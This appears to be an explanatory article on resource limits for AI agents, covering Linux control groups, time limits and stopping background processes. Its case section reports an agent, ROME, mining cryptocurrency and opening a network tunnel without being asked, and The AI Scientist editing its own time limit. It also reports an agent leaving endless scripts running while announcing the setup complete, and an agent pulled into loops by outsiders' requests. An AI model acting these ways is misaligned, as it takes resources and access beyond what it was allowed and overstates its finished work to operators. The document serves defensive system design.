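# Resource limits for AI agents: compute quotas, background processes and stopping work when a task ends

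## How agents use computing resources and what a limit can restrict

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as a shell command, reading the result, and then choosing the next action. An agent that can run programs can use up processor time, memory and money. It may start a web server to check one page and leave it running for a month, or launch a test that never finishes. Resource limits are the caps, time limits and shutdown rules that restrict this use. Most of them come from operating systems and computing clusters, whose operators have long had to share machines among many users. With agents, a model chooses which programs to run, and often nobody reads its commands before they run.

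### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent needs to run the project's tests. The model can only produce a tool call, a structured request that names an action and its arguments. A program called the harness reads the request and carries it out. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) says that with the shell tool OpenAI hosts for developers, the model proposes actions and the platform executes them. According to *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the harness in coding agents such as Claude Code and SWE-agent starts a new process in a sandbox, collects the output and returns it to the model for the next round.

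A process is a running program together with its memory. Any process can start others, and the Linux manual page *fork(2)* calls the new process the child and the one that created it the parent. One test command can therefore result in many processes. For example, the harness launches only a shell, but the shell starts the test runner, which starts a database and several workers.

This family of processes runs in a sandbox, which is either a container or a virtual machine. Processes in a container have their own view of files and other processes, but they share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which allocates processor time and memory. A virtual machine has its own kernel. The supervisor is the software outside the sandbox that starts, limits and stops what runs inside.

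In the common arrangement, described in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), a remote service runs the model while the tools run in local containers. The remote service uses GPUs, processors that do very many calculations at once. Its customers cannot see how much GPU time a request takes, so Choi and colleagues left GPUs out of their measurements. An agent that trains models may also have GPUs in its own sandbox, or it may send jobs to a cluster, a pool of machines that many people share. A cluster scheduler allocates those machines. According to SchedMD, the widely used scheduler Slurm gives users access to machines for some period, starts and monitors their work there, and manages the queue for machines.

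An agent can draw on three pools of computation (the model's, the sandbox's and the cluster's), and a cap on one does not limit the other two. Sharma and Shah (2026) warn in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* that an agent can therefore use model time without limit while appearing idle to the operating system.

Agents use processor time and memory in bursts in the sandbox. Zheng and colleagues recorded 144 runs of software-engineering tasks, with Claude Code as the harness and two models. Averaged over a run, the agents used 13.2% of one processor core with one model and 7.6% with the other. Memory use was near 185 MB, the harness's own footprint, but rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB when a tool call ran tests or installed packages. In the most extreme task, it reached 4 GB and fell back within seconds. *AgentLens* (2026) measured processor use across several agent frameworks. In all but one,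 most tool calls used more processor time than elapsed time, so they kept more than one core busy on average. A cap based on average use will be far too low for these calls.

When the tests finish, the call returns, but the files it created remain because a coding agent normally keeps one container for the whole request. Processes it started may remain too. A background process keeps running after the command that started it has returned, and a daemon is a background process built to run indefinitely. Agents have good reasons to start background processes. For example, testing a website requires a running server.

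*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that a turn of OpenAI's coding agent ends when the model writes a message to the user and requests no further tool call. The message does not itself stop any process. In Claude Code, a background command that the main conversation started keeps running after the final response, though in non-interactive runs it ends shortly after the final result (Anthropic, *Tools reference*). Somebody therefore has to define a task end, the event after which nothing started for the task may keep running without separate permission, and the supervisor has to act on it. Without a defined task end, the likely outcome is background drift, in which processes and schedules keep running, growing or changing things after the work they served is over.

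### Rate, budget and lifetime

A rate limit caps how much of a resource a program may use at one moment, as a narrow pipe caps the flow of water however long the tap stays open. Two processor cores is a rate limit, and so is a ceiling on memory. A budget caps total use over time, like the credit on a prepaid phone: 100 GPU-hours, spent quickly or slowly. A lifetime limit caps how long something may exist, like a parking ticket that runs out at noon whether or not the car has moved. (A quota is an allowance of either of the first two kinds for a task, a team or an account.)

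Published agent systems use all three. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026), an experiment with agents that play puzzle games, capped each agent process at about 5.7 GiB of address space, and child processes inherited the cap. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave its agents a fixed allowance of model calls and showed them how many remained each time they used another tenth. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash sets a hard one-hour timeout for each agent that removes obsolete switches from its code.

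What a limit applies to matters as much as its size. The puzzle experiment capped memory for each process separately, so twelve processes that each reached the cap would have exceeded the host's 64 GiB. The cap was meant to catch the rare runaway program, and it is adequate for that. Claude Code's optional memory cap instead applies to the combined total for all of a session's shell commands.

Limits on cores and lifetime together limit a sandbox's total compute. A sandbox that may use at most *r* cores and exist for at most *L* hours can consume at most *r* × *L* core-hours, so two cores for one hour allow two core-hours. An agent that can open *n* such sandboxes can consume up to *n* × *r* × *L* core-hours, which is a hundred if it opens fifty. This maximum holds only if the lifetime limit ends every process, including child processes that the harness never tracked, and something outside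 the individual sandbox limits *n*.

When a program reaches a limit, the system can slow it or kill it. Slowing works well for processor time, because the kernel can give the program fewer turns and the work still finishes, only later. It works for memory only up to a point, because a build that needs 4 GB cannot run in 2 GB, however long it waits. Linux therefore offers a soft memory threshold, at which the kernel slows the program and tries to reclaim memory, and a hard threshold, at which it kills the program.

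A rate limit alone doesn't bound total use, because an endless loop slowed to half speed still never ends. Killing a process stops its use at once but loses any unsaved work. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the process is the harness itself, the agent's accumulated context is lost too. Killing only the tool command can still mislead the agent. When Claude Code's commands cannot stay under the memory cap, the kernel kills one of them, and the command's result doesn't mention the cap. An agent that sees an unexplained failure may run the command again. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) kills processes more gently. It signals a whole group of them to exit, waits five seconds, and only then forces any still running to stop.

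### Four places to put a limit

The easiest place to set a limit is in the agent's instructions. A developer can write "stop every server you start" in the file the agent reads at the start of a session. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the model treats such a file as "context, not enforced configuration". The model follows longer files less reliably, and if two instructions conflict, it may follow either one.

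The harness carries out every tool call and can set a time limit on it. Claude Code gives a shell command two minutes by default, which the model can extend to as much as ten. After that, the harness usually moves the command to the background and lets it keep running. It stops only a few kinds of command, such as those that begin with "sleep" or contain "git". Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* has a 60-second default, after which the tool stops waiting and the job continues. Both settings limit how long the agent waits, not how long the process can run.

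A harness's sandbox also may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin notes that the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex covers the built-in shell tool, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions. Anthropic likewise lists file tools, external tool servers and hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session) as outside Claude Code's shell sandbox.

The third place to set a limit is in the kernel or the virtual machine. A limit there can apply to the whole process tree without cooperation from the programs in it. Linux does this with control groups, which let the kernel measure, limit and kill a set of processes together. Package managers and test runners launched by OpenAI's Codex inherit its file and network restrictions in a similar way. With a virtual machine, the supervisor can also discard the whole computer. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a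 commercial service from Alibaba Cloud that gives every session its own virtual machine and destroys it when the session ends.

These limits don't apply to work that runs on other machines. If the agent can submit a job to a cluster or rent a server through a cloud provider, the limit has to be set in the cluster scheduler or the cloud account, where someone can cap the agent's total use across all its sandboxes and jobs.

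A limit is enforced if the agent cannot ignore or change it with the access it already has. Otherwise, it is only a request. A written instruction is a request because the agent can ignore it. So is a setting in a file that the agent can edit, even if the harness obeys the file exactly, because the agent can raise the number first. Anthropic separates these cases in Claude Code's configuration. Individual users and projects have their own settings files, and an organisation can deploy managed settings that those files cannot override. The agent could still change the managed settings if permissions on the machine that stores them allowed it. A limit that the supervisor stores outside the sandbox is enforced as long as the sandbox is secure, since no command inside can reach it. Sharma and Shah base their whole design on this separation and treat the model's output as a proposal that fixed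 rules must approve. They propose the design without measurements, but the principle is ordinary operating-system practice and does not depend on how the model behaves.

Enforcement can still fail without the operator noticing. Claude Code applies its memory cap through a control group. If it cannot set one up, it runs commands without a cap and records the reason only in a debug log. An operator who sets a limit should therefore test that it takes effect.

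Requests still have some value because the agent often knows whether a server has been forgotten or the developer wants to look at it later, which the kernel cannot determine. Zheng and colleagues use this knowledge in their controller by having the agent declare what a tool call will need, while the kernel enforces the bounds.

### What resource limits leave open

An agent needs only a few milliseconds of processor time to copy a password file, send it to a stranger, or delete a customer's database with a valid login. Harm of this sort has almost no connection with the amount of computation, so no cap on cores, memory or hours will prevent it.

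Network access needs its own controls. In the hosted containers that Xu and colleagues describe, all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that checks destinations against a list. The container holds only placeholders for passwords and keys, which the proxy replaces with the real values only for approved destinations. Credentials also matter for resource limits, because an agent with a key to a cloud account can rent machines that its sandbox's limits do not cover.

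### Accident, unrequested action and attack

Accidents are the most obvious cause of unwanted resource use. Piao and colleagues note that agent-written code may produce infinite loops, resource leaks and memory overflows. The best related figures come from Zheng and colleagues, who looked for retry groups, meaning three or more consecutive runs of the same test command. They found them in 28 of 33 runs with one model and 108 of 111 with the other, with up to 56 retries in a row. In the worst case, the repeated runs left 502 MB of memory unreleased. These figures don't measure how often accidents happen, because rerunning tests after each change is also a normal way to fix bugs, and the count does not separate useful repeats from stuck ones. But the unreleased memory shows how a memory cap that is high enough for the first run can kill the fifth. Almost any limit helps against accidents, even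 a crude one in the harness, because the agent is not trying to get around it.

An agent may also use resources in ways that nobody requested. One example is ROME, an experimental agent whose developers reported cryptomining (computation that earns cryptocurrency) during its training. In a more ordinary case, an agent might raise a memory cap because the cap prevents it from finishing a build. The agent can read its instructions, edit files and start processes under any name, so the limit has to be set where the agent can't change it, in the kernel, the virtual machine or the account.

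An outside attacker may act through the agent or bypass it. Sharma and Shah's list of threats includes malicious instructions planted in material the agent reads, compromised tools, and an attack on the control software itself. Piao and colleagues give the more ordinary example of an agent that grades programming exams and has to run students' submissions, which may include a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine can't start anything else. A cap on the number of processes stops the fork bomb. A patient attacker is harder to stop because they can choose a workload that stays under every cap, come back after the task ends, or spread the work over many accounts. An operator also needs account-wide budgets, control of the network, and a way to revoke stolen credentials to defend against such an attacker.

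All three appear to the kernel as a process that uses a lot of processor time. A limit is useful largely because it can take effect before anyone knows the cause. Someone still has to find the cause afterwards, because restarting the task makes sense if a test hung but not if there was an intruder.

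## Recorded cases of mining, endless loops and leftover processes

Few developers have published accounts of agents misusing or wasting computing resources, and those accounts contain few measurements. The best known comes from a team affiliated with Alibaba that built ROME, an open-source agent model. *Let It Flow* (Wang et al., 2025) introduces the model and mostly covers training methods and benchmark scores, but a short passage on safety data describes what happened on the team's servers.

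### Mining on the ROME training servers

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some resembled cryptomining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network rule or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

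The developers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their own system records and with the logs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks many times and strengthening whatever behaviour scores well. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with attempts in which the agent called tools and ran code. The model's logs for those attempts showed the agent starting the tool calls that led to the traffic.

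Wang and colleagues report that an agent used GPU capacity meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. In what they call the most striking instance, the agent also opened an outbound connection that let an outside computer access the cloud machine. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

The first warning came from network monitoring, and a GPU quota might not have produced one. A training job is allowed to use its GPUs for the whole run, so a miner on those GPUs stays within the job's quota. The limit has to distinguish between processes inside the job. The simplest way is to give the sandbox where the agent's commands run no access to GPUs, which is a minor restriction when the tasks are ordinary software engineering.

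The passage doesn't give the GPU-hours, duration or cost of the mining, or the number of attempts that involved it, so readers can't work out the size of the loss. The developers mention a statistical analysis of their logs but include no statistics from it. Their sandbox software lets an operator set each sandbox's resources and check its consumption, but the passage doesn't specify which settings applied or how the agent's code reached the GPUs.

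The case also lacks independent confirmation. When Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought it to wide attention in March, neither the researchers nor Alibaba had responded to a request for comment. The summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is an AI-generated digest of news coverage, so it is not an independent source. The entry's explanation of why the case counts as an incident refers to an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit about a chatbot. All of this coverage is based on the same few paragraphs by the developers.

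### Which model acted, and why

Readers who discussed the paper online doubted several parts of the story. One asked whether ROME was the model that did the mining. The passage about the mining appears in the part of the paper on collecting data, before the part on training, and it begins with the team generating example runs. Stronger models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, produced many of those examples, and ROME later learned from them. On this reading, one of those stronger models did the mining.

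The wording gives some support to this reading, since the paragraphs about the incident refer only to "the agent" and never name ROME. But they also place the behaviour "during iterative RL optimization", and the developers matched the firewall alerts to their reinforcement-learning (RL) logs. The teachers were finished models that the team used to produce examples, so the agent in these logs was probably a model the team was training. It could have been an earlier version of ROME whose failures then supplied safety data for the final one. I think this is the most natural reading, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to be sure.

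Other readers suspected that an employee had used the servers to mine, or that an outsider had planted instructions for the agent to find. The matching timestamps alone can't rule out either, because a malicious software package would also run only when the agent ran code. The logs of the agent starting the relevant tool calls are better evidence, but the passage doesn't reproduce them. The developers rule out task prompts that asked for mining, but don't say whether they checked the files and web pages the agent read, where an outsider could have hidden such a prompt.

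The motive is even less certain. The developers call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use. This could mean that the agent sought money or computing power to help with its task, or only that the actions were by-products of training. Some news reports chose the first meaning. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* says that the optimisation process identified extra computing and financial resources as useful for the agent's objectives. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes mining as a way to reach a high score. The passage contains no evidence for either claim, such as a record of the agent's reasoning or a comparison of scores with and without mining.

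A social media post that one participant in the discussion presented as Alibaba's follow-up gave a more mundane explanation. According to the post, the team had asked a model to investigate unusual processor use on a server, and the model simulated a cryptocurrency miner so that there would be a suspicious process to find. The post adds that this happened inside a strictly isolated sandbox, that monitoring caught it immediately, and that it affected nothing outside.

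If this is accurate, the agent misunderstood a security exercise and was not trying to make money. However, the post does not fit well with the paper, which describes violations that recurred over several runs, traffic that reached the firewall, and behaviour "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox". The post may describe a different incident or only one of several, and nobody in the discussion established that the poster spoke for the developers.

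A reader also ran the paper through an AI-text detector, which attributed most of it to humans but the account of the incident to an AI. Participants disagreed about how reliable such detectors are. Even if the result is right, the incident may still have happened, since researchers can use a model to write up real events. But the result is a reason not to base a theory of the agent's motives on a word like "instrumental", which the model that wrote the account may have chosen.

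Most of these disputes matter little for setting limits, because a sandbox without GPU access blocks GPU mining by ROME, a teacher model or a dishonest employee working through the sandbox. They matter much more for estimating how often agents will start mining without being asked, which can't be determined from one unconfirmed case.

### What the developers changed

Axios reported, and Live Science repeated, that the researchers responded by tightening restrictions on the model and improving its training. The passage supports only the claim about training. The team collected scenarios with security problems and built a system that inserted them into otherwise ordinary tasks. In one example, a code-editing task encourages the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. The team then produced model runs that avoided the problem and used them in later training.

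The passage mentions no change to the sandbox, the network rules or access to GPUs. It also doesn't mention that someone stopped ROME after the alarms, as Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports. The developers may well have done all of these things without writing them down. But the paper offers no evidence that a stricter sandbox solved the problem, although a reader who takes the news reports at face value will believe it did.

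Safety training of this kind is meant to make agents stay within limits, but it doesn't enforce them. The passage also gives no count of violations before and after the training, so its effect is unknown.

### Endless loops from routine requests

The best-documented case of leftover processes is in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment where twenty invited AI researchers spent two weeks in February probing a group of agents and trying to cause trouble. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to a shell, stored memory, messaging and a scheduler. Each had its own virtual machine, which stayed on around the clock, and an owner who administered it. The agents had unrestricted use of the shell and could edit their own operating instructions.

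The fourth case study tested whether someone other than the owner could draw the agents into endless loops. It took four attempts, all through the chat service Discord.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to check its files for recent changes and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash applied this stopping condition sensibly. It found one changed file, kept checking less and less often for about three minutes, then declared the files stable and stopped.

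The second request had no clear end. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then watch that file for signs that it was out of date, so every check would change the file Ash was checking. Ash didn't get stuck in a loop itself, but it started two background scripts that were infinite loops, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!"

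The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly predicted wasted resources, file conflicts and processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left the two scripts running anyway and offered to build a version that could handle more files. This is a good reason to have a supervisor stop leftover processes by default instead of relying on the agent to clean up.

A cap on processor use would probably have missed these scripts. Shapira and colleagues don't report how much processor time they used, but a script that writes the time and then sleeps needs very little. Such a script becomes a problem because it never ends, or because the agent starts another one for every similar request. A lifetime limit would have ended both scripts. A rule that stops a task's processes when the task ends would also have ended them, if the supervisor had treated Ash's announcement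 as the end.

In the third attempt, Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for a twin's and began posting its source code for comparison. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

In the fourth, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept replying and designed an unrequested protocol for coordinating. Flux also created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

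Unlike a background script, a scheduled job may have no process between runs, only an entry in a schedule. If a supervisor kills every process when a task ends but leaves the schedule in place, the job will start again at its next scheduled time.

### Nine days or one hour

Two versions of *Agents of Chaos* give different lengths for the agents' conversation. The version published on 23 February reports at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The project's web edition reports about one hour, on 8 February, after which the agents ended their own relay jobs. The nine-day figure still appears in summaries based on the 23 February version.

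The shorter figure is better supported. The web edition links its account to dated chat logs, including the point where the agents stopped the jobs. The first version also contradicts itself, describing the exchange as ongoing at the time of writing in one place and as interrupted by the owner after more than a week in another.

The token count also fits an hour better than nine days. Over nine days, 60,000 tokens would average about 280 an hour for both agents together, or a paragraph or two of text. Two agents that answer each other promptly would produce far more. Over one hour, the average would be 1,000 tokens a minute, which is a believable pace for a conversation.

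The web edition's case study gives the new duration without explaining the old one. The most likely explanation is that the researchers first counted from the start of the conversation to the day they wrote it up, and later found in the logs that the messages had stopped long before. With the correction, the case is much less dramatic, and the agents rather than the owner ended the loop.

The correction does not affect the finding about background processes, since both versions report the two endless scripts and the indefinite job. Neither version makes clear how long these ran. Flux's job to check for messages may have been among those the agents removed after an hour. Scheduled jobs in OpenClaw also often failed to run before the team upgraded the software on 10 February, two days after the relay, so an indefinite job may have done very little at first.

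The study doesn't show how common such leftovers are, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples and state that they did not estimate failure rates. They had also removed OpenClaw's usual restrictions on tools and let strangers talk to the agents, against the framework's security advice. Their agents rarely set up scheduled jobs unless the owner told them to. An ordinary deployment with one careful user might produce fewer leftovers, though a request to "keep an eye on this file" is not unusual.

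The opposite mistake happened earlier in the same project. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. An operator who sees only a process's activity can't always tell a runaway loop from work that somebody wants, so it helps to save the agent's state before shutting it down.

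### Outsiders who use up the owner's resources

Someone other than Ash's owner set off its scripts, which used the resources of the owner's machine. So if an agent accepts requests from anyone, an outsider can use its computer's resources without breaking in. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which planted instructions caused agents to repeat actions in infinite loops in more than 80% of attempts.

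In another of Shapira and colleagues' case studies, a researcher tried this with storage. She asked two agents, neither of which she owned, to remember all their conversations with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. After ten of them, the mail server stopped working normally, and the agents had not warned the owner that storage was filling up.

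Ten such attachments total only about 100 MB, and each agent had a 20 GB disk, so they would not have reached a limit on the whole disk. A smaller limit on the mailbox could have made the attack easier, because a full mailbox also rejects the owner's mail. A separate allowance for each sender would have helped, because a stranger could then use up only her own share.

An intruder who mines cryptocurrency earns money for as long as the process runs, so they have a reason to stay under the caps. An attacker trying to disable a server lacks this incentive, and the damage is visible as soon as the server fails.

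### An agent that extended its own time limit

These problems are older than the current generation of agents. *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., August 2024) describes a system that devised machine-learning experiments, ran them and wrote papers about the results. In one run, the system wrote experiment code that relaunched itself, and Python processes kept multiplying until a person intervened. In another, it saved a checkpoint after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

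When some experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It had permission to change that code, and doing so was an easy way to let the experiments finish. Nothing suggests that it was trying to escape control. The system's models are long out of date, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how often a current agent would do the same.

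The table lists the limit that would have capped resource use in each case. These are judgements based on the published descriptions, since nobody has rerun the cases with the limits in place.

| Case | Cause | Resource used | How people noticed | Limit that would have bounded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining on the ROME training servers | Agent's unrequested action, according to its developers; motive unknown | GPU capacity, amount unpublished | Firewall alerts, then a comparison with training logs | No GPU access from the agent's sandbox; a lifetime limit on the sandbox |
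| Ash's two background scripts | Routine request without a clear end | Processor time on the owner's machine, unmeasured | Researchers were watching the test | A lifetime limit, or stopping all processes at task end |
| Message relay between Ash and Flux | Request to keep replying, with no stopping condition | Model tokens; first version gives about 60,000 | Researchers were watching the test | A token budget and an expiry date for scheduled jobs |
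| Overloaded mail server | Deliberate test by someone other than the owner | About 100 MB of mail storage | Owner checked the server during the test | A storage allowance for each sender |
| The AI Scientist's relaunches | Experiment code that started itself again | A growing number of processes | A person had to intervene | A cap on the number of processes |
| The AI Scientist's longer time limit | Time limit in code the system could edit | Extra running time | Researchers found the attempted edits | A time limit enforced outside the sandbox |

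## Limits on processor time, memory and process count

The experiment code in The AI Scientist kept launching new Python processes until a person stepped in. The Linux kernel can prevent this, because it creates every process and can refuse to create more. Operators set such limits through control groups, which also limit processor time and memory. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), part of the kernel's official documentation, describes how control groups work for programs of any kind. There are few measurements of how well they suit agents, and most come from one study.

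### A tree of groups

Control groups form a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one group. When a process starts a child, the kernel puts the child in the same group. So if a supervisor places the sandbox's first process in a group, the shell, test runner and database started from that process join the same group.

Each group appears as a directory in a special file system. The supervisor creates a group by making a directory, adds a process by writing its process ID to a file there, and sets a limit by writing to another file, such as memory.max. A new group has no limits of its own until someone sets them.

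A limit on a group covers everything below it in the tree. Lower groups can have stricter limits, but they can't exceed the limits above them. Suppose a group for all agents has a 16 GB memory cap and contains ten task groups, each capped at 4 GB. Any one task can use up to 4 GB, but the ten together can't use more than 16 GB.

This makes it possible to let the sandbox manage its own part of the tree, which Heo calls delegation. Programs in the sandbox can then create subgroups and divide their allowance among them. The programs can't change the limits on their top group. They also can't move a process out of it, because moving one out requires write access to a group higher up.

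These protections depend on permissions, and the rule about moving processes applies only to users without root (administrator) privileges. An agent in a container that runs as root and can write to the host's control-group files could raise its own cap. A correctly configured control-group namespace prevents this. It hides the groups above the sandbox, and the kernel rejects attempts from inside to change the top group's limits.

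### Processor time

The cpu.max setting consists of two numbers, an amount of processor time and a period, both in microseconds. The default period is 100 ms. A setting of "200000 100000" allows a group up to 200 ms of processor time in every 100 ms of real time, which is as much as two cores use when they run continuously.

The group can still spread its work over more than two cores. If it has eight busy threads (parts of a program that can run at the same time) on eight cores, they use up the 200 ms of processor time in 25 ms. The kernel then stops all eight for the remaining 75 ms and lets them continue in the next period. *CFS Bandwidth Control*, in the Linux kernel documentation, calls this throttling. The program gets no error message.

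A cryptocurrency miner under this cap can still use two cores, or 48 core-hours a day, compared with 576 if it had all of a 24-core machine. The cap prevents more than 90% of the lost processor time, but the rest keeps accumulating until something ends the process.

An optional burst setting lets a group save unused processor time for later, up to one period's allowance. With a two-core cap, that is 200 ms of processor time, which makes little difference to a test run that keeps eight cores busy for several seconds. An operator who wants such tests to finish quickly has to raise the cap.

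The other main processor setting, cpu.weight, takes effect only when groups compete for processor time. The default weight is 100. If an agent's group keeps that weight and a website's group has 300, the agent gets a quarter of the processor time while both are busy. When the website is idle, the agent can use all of it. A weight therefore protects the website's speed but does not limit the agent's total use, so a cryptocurrency miner in the agent's group could use every core at night when the website is idle.

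The kernel also counts the periods in which it throttled a group. A program that computes without a break reaches its cap in nearly every period, so a high count can alert an operator to a cryptocurrency miner, but a long compilation also produces a high count.

### Memory

In control groups, memory.high sets a soft memory threshold. When a group exceeds it, the kernel slows the group's processes and can reclaim memory by discarding cached copies of files or moving data to swap space on the disk. Exceeding the threshold doesn't make the kernel kill any processes, and in extreme conditions the group's memory use can continue to grow.

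The hard threshold is memory.max. If a group reaches it and the kernel can't free enough memory, the out-of-memory killer ends a process in that group, but none outside it. Losing one process can still disrupt the rest of a task. For example, a test runner may keep waiting for a database that has been killed. An operator can instead tell the kernel to kill the whole group, but then the harness should be in a different group so that it survives.

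Swap space has a separate limit. If an operator sets only memory.max, a runaway program may fill the swap space before the kernel kills it.

Heo recommends memory.high as the main control because strict caps require an accurate forecast of what a program will need. In an earlier version of control groups, most users avoided unwanted kills by setting loose caps, which wasted memory. A program that exceeds memory.high keeps running, so a supervisor has time to give it more memory or stop it. Without a supervisor, a program that leaks memory could run very slowly for hours. The hard cap is still useful as a backstop against buggy or malicious programs.

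The kernel records each group's peak memory and how many of its processes the out-of-memory killer has killed. A harness could use these records to tell the agent why a command failed. Claude Code's command results don't include this information.

### Number of processes

The pids.max setting caps the number of processes in a group. When a group reaches the cap, its existing processes keep running, but the kernel blocks new ones and returns an error to the program that tried to create them.

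The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* gives an example in which a group is capped at two processes. A shell in the group tries to run two commands at once, which would exceed the cap, and the attempt fails. The shell then moves to a subgroup with no cap of its own and tries again. This also fails because the parent group's cap still applies.

The same cap limits a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. If every copy starts another at each step, one process becomes 1,024 after ten steps. With a cap of 200, the growth ends during the eighth step, and programs elsewhere on the machine can still start processes. A memory cap is a poor substitute because, as Heo notes, a fork bomb is likely to reach the machine's limit on processes before it reaches a memory limit.

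The 200 copies remain, though, and may keep trying to start more processes, using all the processor time that cpu.max allows. The agent may also be unable to clean up, since a clean-up command in the same group needs a new process too. A supervisor outside the group can still freeze the group or kill every process in it.

A process cap does not stop a program that starts one successor and then exits, because the count never rises above two. The cap must leave room for threads, which the kernel also counts. A test suite with eight workers of 20 threads each counts as 160 toward the cap.

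None of these settings would have stopped The AI Scientist from filling nearly a terabyte of storage with checkpoints. Control groups can limit how fast a program writes to a disk, but a cap on total storage has to be set separately.

### What coding agents used

To choose sensible values for these settings, an operator needs to know what agents normally use. *AgentCgroup*, which Zheng and colleagues published in February 2026, gives some guidance from 144 runs on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of programming tasks from public code repositories. The model GLM-4.7-Flash attempted 111 tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 33 of the same ones. All the runs used one machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, and the researchers sampled processor and memory use once a second.

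Average processor use was low (13.2% of one core with Haiku, 7.6% with GLM), partly because tools ran for only 13% to 24% of total task time. The rest of the time, the agent was waiting for the model or the container was starting up.

Memory therefore limits how many agents can share a machine. If each agent may need 2 to 4 GB at its peak, a machine with 128 GB has room for 32 to 64 agents. Even 64 agents would use less than 36% of the machine's processor time.

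Memory use rose above the harness's 185 MB baseline in bursts of one to two seconds, and the size of the bursts depended on the command. With Haiku, 95% of test runs added no more than 518 MB, while Git commands added 13.5 MB on average.

With Haiku, 98.5% of the bursts above 300 MB happened during tool calls, compared with only 67.3% with GLM. Limits that apply only during tool calls could therefore miss about a third of GLM's bursts.

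Peak memory ranged from 197 MB in the lightest task to about 4 GB in the heaviest. Zheng and colleagues also argue that demand is hard to predict from one run of a task to the next, but their evidence is thin. They ran one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with different code changes each time. These running times don't show how much peak memory varies between runs.

### Why one fixed memory cap fits badly

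The heaviest task involved pydicom, a software library for medical images. The task's memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times as much. The true peak may have been higher, since sampling once a second can miss the top of a short burst.

A fixed memory cap just above 4,060 MB lets this task's tests finish. But if the operator also reserves that much memory for the task, about 94% of it is unused on average, and a 128 GB machine has room for only about 32 such tasks.

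A lower cap saves memory, but the kernel kills the tests when they exceed it. Piao and colleagues give 2 GB as an example limit for agents that analyse data. That is almost eight times the pydicom task's average use, but only about half the tests' peak.

Setting memory.high for the whole container doesn't solve the problem either. Zheng and colleagues point out that the kernel can't distinguish the harness's memory from the tool's when both are in one group. The kernel may therefore slow down the harness when a test uses too much memory.

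The waste is avoidable because a cap doesn't have to reserve memory, and the kernel allows the caps on a machine to add up to more memory than the machine has. If 100 agents all behaved like the one in the pydicom task, each with a cap just above 4 GB, together they would use about 26 GB on average. More than 25 of them would have to peak at the same moment to fill 128 GB, and Zheng and colleagues found that peak demand occurs less than 2% of the time.

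If the peaks came at random, this would almost never happen. But agents that start similar tasks together may also run their tests together, and memory peaks in the study tended to come in the second half of a run. An operator who relies on this kind of sharing should start agents at different times or limit how many heavy test runs happen at once. Otherwise the machine may run out of memory, and the kernel may kill a process that belongs to someone else.

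The pydicom task is also an extreme case. *AgentCgroup* compares the task's peak-to-average memory ratio of 15.4 with typical ratios for other cloud software, such as 2 to 3 for microservices (small programs that together make up a larger application), which makes agents look more unusual than they are. An agent that averages 200 MB and peaks at 500 MB has a ratio of only 2.5, and a single cap would suit it reasonably well.

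### A separate limit for each tool call

Zheng and colleagues built a controller that can give a test suite a higher memory threshold than a Git command. They put a small wrapper program in front of the shell. Whenever the harness runs a shell command, the wrapper creates a child group, moves the command into it, and removes the group when the command exits. It also records the command's running time and peak memory. The harness needs no changes, and its own memory is no longer counted in the same group as the tool's.

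The agent's overall group still needs a cap. Without one, an agent that runs ten commands at the same time gets ten separate allowances. The kernel can't remove a group that contains a running process, so if a command leaves a server running in the background, the server's group remains and a person or program has to decide whether to stop the server.

When memory runs short, the controller first slows low-priority groups and then freezes them. It avoids killing processes where it can, to preserve the agent's context. A frozen process stops running but keeps its memory, so freezing mainly prevents the shortage from getting worse. More memory becomes available only when another process finishes or the kernel moves some of the frozen process's data to swap space.

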